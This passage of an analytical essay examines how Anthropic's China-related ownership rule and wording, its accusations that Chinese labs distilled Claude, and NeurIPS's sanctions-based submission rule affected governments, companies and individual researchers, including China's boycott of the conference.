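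A rule based on compulsion should also account for what other governments can demand. After the Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic, foreign governments could reasonably hesitate to depend on Claude. Beijing already acted on similar worries about American suppliers in 2023, when it told operators of critical infrastructure to stop buying chips from Micron.

Anthropic doesn't avoid every authoritarian government. Two days before it announced the ownership rule, it announced a funding round whose investors included the sovereign wealth fund of Qatar, a hereditary monarchy. Anthropic could reply that a minority investor doesn't control it and that Qatar isn't close to building a frontier model. That would be fair, but it means the rule depends on rivalry as well as authoritarianism. In his case for a democratic lead, Amodei ranks governments partly by their strength in AI, which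 explains the choice of countries better than the word "authoritarian" does.

### "Adversarial nations like China"

In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that the legal pressure on Chinese-controlled companies exists regardless of "the personal preferences of the individuals at those companies". This wording separates the government from the people it can coerce. But two sentences earlier, Anthropic referred to "adversarial nations like China".

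The word "nation" can mean a state or a people. Anthropic fairly clearly meant the state, since its argument concerns laws and intelligence services, and further down it used the more exact phrase "adversarial military and intelligence services". American regulations are similarly inconsistent. In 2025 the Commerce Department's list of "foreign adversaries" named China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Russia as countries, but for Venezuela it named only Nicolás Maduro and his regime.

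Yao Shunyu, a physicist who had joined Anthropic in October 2024 and worked on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, resigned 15 days after the announcement. He started at Google DeepMind on 29 September. In *My infant year as an AI researcher*, Yao (2025) attributed about 40 per cent of his decision to his strong disagreement with Anthropic's "anti-china statements", especially the one that called China an "adversarial nation". He believed most people at the company would disagree with that description, but he didn't think he could stay.

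The other 60 per cent, he wrote, was "more complicated" and mostly involved internal information that he couldn't share. He added that Anthropic had been his only job in AI, and that he didn't want a single laboratory to bias his experience. He still considered the company one of the best places for physicists to start in AI.

Yao's post is good evidence that the wording contributed to his departure, but weak evidence about his colleagues, because he gave only his impression of their views. The South China Morning Post reported a similar complaint from an unnamed former OpenAI employee, who said the company's statements about China made some technical staff uneasy.

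"Adversarial government" would have barred the same customers while making clear whom Anthropic considered an adversary. The Committee of 100's experiment suggests that such a change in wording can affect how Americans see Chinese immigrants. But the change might not have kept Yao from leaving. He objected to more than one statement, and he didn't say whether he thought the original phrase insulted Chinese people or was also unfair to China's government.

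Translation again changed the distinction between the state and its people. The Chinese-language news site 51.ca's *“强烈反对”公司反华言论,姚顺宇宣布跳槽* reproduces a Global Times account that renders "adversarial nation" as *dídùi guójiā*, "hostile state", which is harsher than the English but more clearly means a state. Yao's "anti-china statements" becomes *fǎn Huá*, the usual Chinese term for "anti-China", but *Huá* also appears in the word for people of Chinese descent. The account also attributes Anthropic's phrase to an internal document, although the company had published it on its website.

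Anthropic's executives later chose their words more carefully, whether or not Yao's departure was a reason. Chhabra distinguished China's government from its people in his Senate testimony, and Amodei did the same in *The Adolescence of Technology*.

### When a company's act counts as the state's

Beijing's power to give a company orders doesn't show that it ordered everything the company has done. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of copying Claude's abilities. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reports more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributes more than 13 million of these exchanges to MiniMax and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. OpenAI had already made a similar accusation against DeepSeek.

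Distillation is legitimate, as Anthropic acknowledged, and laboratories routinely use it to make smaller versions of their own models. Anthropic accuses these companies of using false accounts, breaking its terms of service and evading its regional ban. Fortune (2026) raised the question of where standard industry practice begins. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) linked the accusation to growing American concern about "Chinese firms", a much larger group than the three that Anthropic named.

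Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a private company's act counts as the state's if the company was using governmental powers given to it by law, if it acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control, or if the state later adopted the act as its own. According to the commission's commentary, state ownership alone is not enough.

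By that standard, the 2025 hacking campaign was an act of the Chinese state if Anthropic was right that a state-sponsored group ran it. The case for treating the distillation as a state act is much weaker, because a company with a weaker model has a commercial motive to copy a stronger one. Anthropic did report that DeepSeek sometimes asked Claude for politically safe answers to questions about dissidents and party leaders. This suggests that DeepSeek was trying to satisfy China's censors, but not that the censors had told it to copy Claude. The judge in Linwei Ding's case similarly distinguished theft from espionage.

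A company choosing its customers needs less proof than a court does. Anthropic can refuse to serve DeepSeek because DeepSeek broke its terms, without showing that Beijing was involved. The ownership rule adds little protection against such conduct because the accounts were already fraudulent, so Anthropic also has to detect customers who lie about who they are.

American companies have taken material without permission too. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Few people would treat those downloads as an act of the US government or as evidence about the honesty of Americans.

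### The NeurIPS handbook

On 23 March, NeurIPS published a handbook for its 2026 conference. Caixin's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026) reports that the handbook explicitly tied submissions to US sanctions for the first time. The NeurIPS Foundation wrote that American law barred it from providing services to "individuals representing sanctioned institutions", and that services included peer review, editing and publishing. It therefore couldn't accept papers from those institutions. *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy* (2026), an analysis of the dispute, preserves the original wording.

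The foundation indicated which institutions it meant by linking to a search tool run by the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC), which covers several lists with very different legal effects. Americans may do almost no business with people and organizations on the list of Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs). Another list covers companies that the Treasury links to China's military and surveillance industries, including Huawei and the chipmaker SMIC, and only bars Americans from trading their securities. The surveillance companies Megvii and CloudWalk also appeared in the tool, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

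WIRED's *AI Research Is Getting Harder to Separate From Geopolitics* reports that the linked database also included the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts exports to many Chinese companies and several universities. Other accounts mention only OFAC's tool, which doesn't contain that list. The disagreement matters because a scientist at one of those universities would have had trouble telling whether the ban covered her.

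| American list | What it restricts | Handbook of 23 March | Revised rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specially Designated Nationals | Almost all dealings, including services | Barred | Barred |
| Chinese military-industrial companies | Trade in the companies' securities | Barred | Admitted |
| Entity List | Exports of listed goods, software and technology | Accounts differ | Admitted, unless also an SDN |

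The foundation is a California non-profit, so it must obey US sanctions, but the law never required it to refuse papers from Huawei. Even for SDNs, it is unclear whether reviewing a paper is a forbidden service. According to *The NeurIPS Sanctions Controversy*, no court has ruled on the question. In a 2024 settlement, OFAC accepted that sanctioned people could speak at a public conference under certain conditions, but reviewing may differ because it involves several rounds of advice on how to improve a paper. The Transmitter's *Neuroscience conference policy draws confusion, apology* recounts that in 2004 OFAC reversed a ruling that would have required journals to get permission before editing papers from embargoed countries.

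In 2019, export controls had already led the engineering society IEEE to stop Huawei employees from reviewing papers. IEEE let them resume after the Commerce Department clarified the rules. Yasser Roudi, an Iranian-born professor at King's College London, told The Transmitter that NeurIPS should have explained whether it had asked OFAC for exemptions.

NeurIPS at first defended the rule as a legal requirement, then reversed it on 27 March. NeurIPS (2026) said it had linked to a tool covering "a significantly broader set of restrictions" than the law required, and blamed a miscommunication between the foundation and its legal team. It accepted responsibility and apologised for the alarm it had caused. Baptista reported for Reuters that earlier restrictions had applied only to SDNs, which fits the explanation that the broader rule was a mistake.

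The evidence about the companies supported the rule fairly well. The Treasury had listed Megvii, CloudWalk and another surveillance company, SenseTime, in 2021, alleging that their technology helped the authorities track Uyghurs. But a paper on image compression by a SenseTime employee is not evidence that its author helped track anyone. The Treasury had also chosen a much milder penalty than exclusion from science.

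### Authors and co-authors

The rule directly affected individual researchers, because they write the conference papers. A researcher at Huawei would have been unable to publish at NeurIPS, whatever she worked on. Because most papers have several authors, the rule would also have affected people who had never worked for a listed company. The Wire China describes the ban as covering the listed institutions' collaborators.

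The number of outsiders such a rule affects depends on who writes with whom. For example, if 120 researchers at listed companies each have one six-author paper, and no two of them share a paper, the rule blocks 120 papers and affects 600 co-authors from elsewhere. If they write in groups of three, with three outsiders on each paper, it blocks 40 papers and affects only 120 outsiders. The rule therefore affects the most outsiders where companies and universities work together most.

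Collaboration between Chinese and American AI researchers may already be declining. Marina Zhang of the University of Technology Sydney, who analysed 1.4 million publications, told The Wire China that it had peaked in 2019. An earlier WIRED analysis found that researchers from the two countries had largely continued to collaborate at NeurIPS. These findings can both be true because NeurIPS is a small part of the field.

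Some researchers outside the listed companies protested. At least six publicly turned down invitations to serve as area chairs, the senior researchers who oversee reviews. One was Nan Jiang of the University of Illinois, who asked why NeurIPS was the only major conference in its field with such a policy. Tan Zhi Xuan, a computer scientist in Singapore, refused to review papers although she had no connection with a listed institution or a sanctioned country. Yuliang Xiu of Westlake University in China pointed out that some of the sanctioned companies had sponsored NeurIPS.

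### The response of Chinese scientific bodies

On 25 March the China Computer Federation called on Chinese researchers not to submit papers to NeurIPS or review for it. The threat was serious because, according to WIRED, about half of the papers in 2025 came from researchers with a Chinese academic background. The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST) stopped funding scientists' travel to the conference and announced that it would no longer count NeurIPS 2026 papers as achievements when assessing researchers for funding. The Standard's *China boycotts top AI conference after ban on papers* mentions an exception for papers whose academic impact Chinese learned societies had assessed.

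*China Science Body Condemns NeurIPS Over Alleged Politicization* (Tang, 2026) reports that CAST accused NeurIPS of bringing "political hegemony" into academic exchange. CAST's complaint about the handbook was fair, but its own measures also used politics to decide where scientists could usefully publish. CAST meant to punish an American foundation, but its measures mainly hurt Chinese scientists, most of whom worked for institutions that the handbook had never barred.

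Foreign co-authors could also suffer if a Chinese colleague no longer wanted to submit their joint paper. One researcher at a Chinese university told The Wire China that the decision was difficult because his collaborators came from different regions and companies and had different priorities. A former area chair said that many of his peers would not submit because they feared that others in China would consider it "politically incorrect" and that their careers would suffer.

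NeurIPS could only partly escape Chinese criticism by changing its conduct. In mid-April, weeks after the apology, CAST still refused to count the papers. CAST may have wanted to discourage American conferences from trying again, or to build up Chinese ones. The Wire China reports that it had approached domestic organisers about making their conferences more competitive. Either aim would be understandable, but a young scientist who needed her paper to count could satisfy CAST only by publishing elsewhere.

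CAST is officially a people's organisation under the party's leadership, so there is more reason to link its measures to the party-state than there is for MiniMax's false accounts. But the measures don't show what Chinese scientists wanted. Some joined the boycott willingly, others went along with it, and a researcher from Peking University is still one of the 2026 conference's tutorial chairs.

### The rule that remains

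Under its revised policy, *Institutional Eligibility*, NeurIPS still rejects papers from Specially Designated Nationals (SDNs) and from anyone it "reasonably believes represents or is affiliated with an SDN". NeurIPS doesn't define affiliation, so a visiting student or part-time adviser at a listed institution might count. It will consider papers from institutions that are not SDNs, so Huawei's researchers can submit papers again.

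The narrower kind of rule can also affect authors. Machine Heart's *ICLR Retracts Oral Acceptance Over Sanctions*, which relies on a social media post, reports that in April ICLR, another leading AI conference, withdrew a paper on computer-aided design that it had accepted in January. Four of the five reviewers had given the paper an 8 and the other had given it a 6. Reviewers normally can't see where authors work. The organisers then noticed that the authors had done the research at a Russian AI institute that had been an SDN since August 2024.

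If that account is right, ICLR applied the same rule to Russians that Chinese researchers would face. It may also have had little legal choice, since SDN status carries much heavier restrictions than Huawei's listing. A company can sometimes get off an American list like these, as the phone maker Xiaomi did in 2021 after suing the Pentagon. The paper's authors could have looked for another employer, but that would not have changed where they had done the work.
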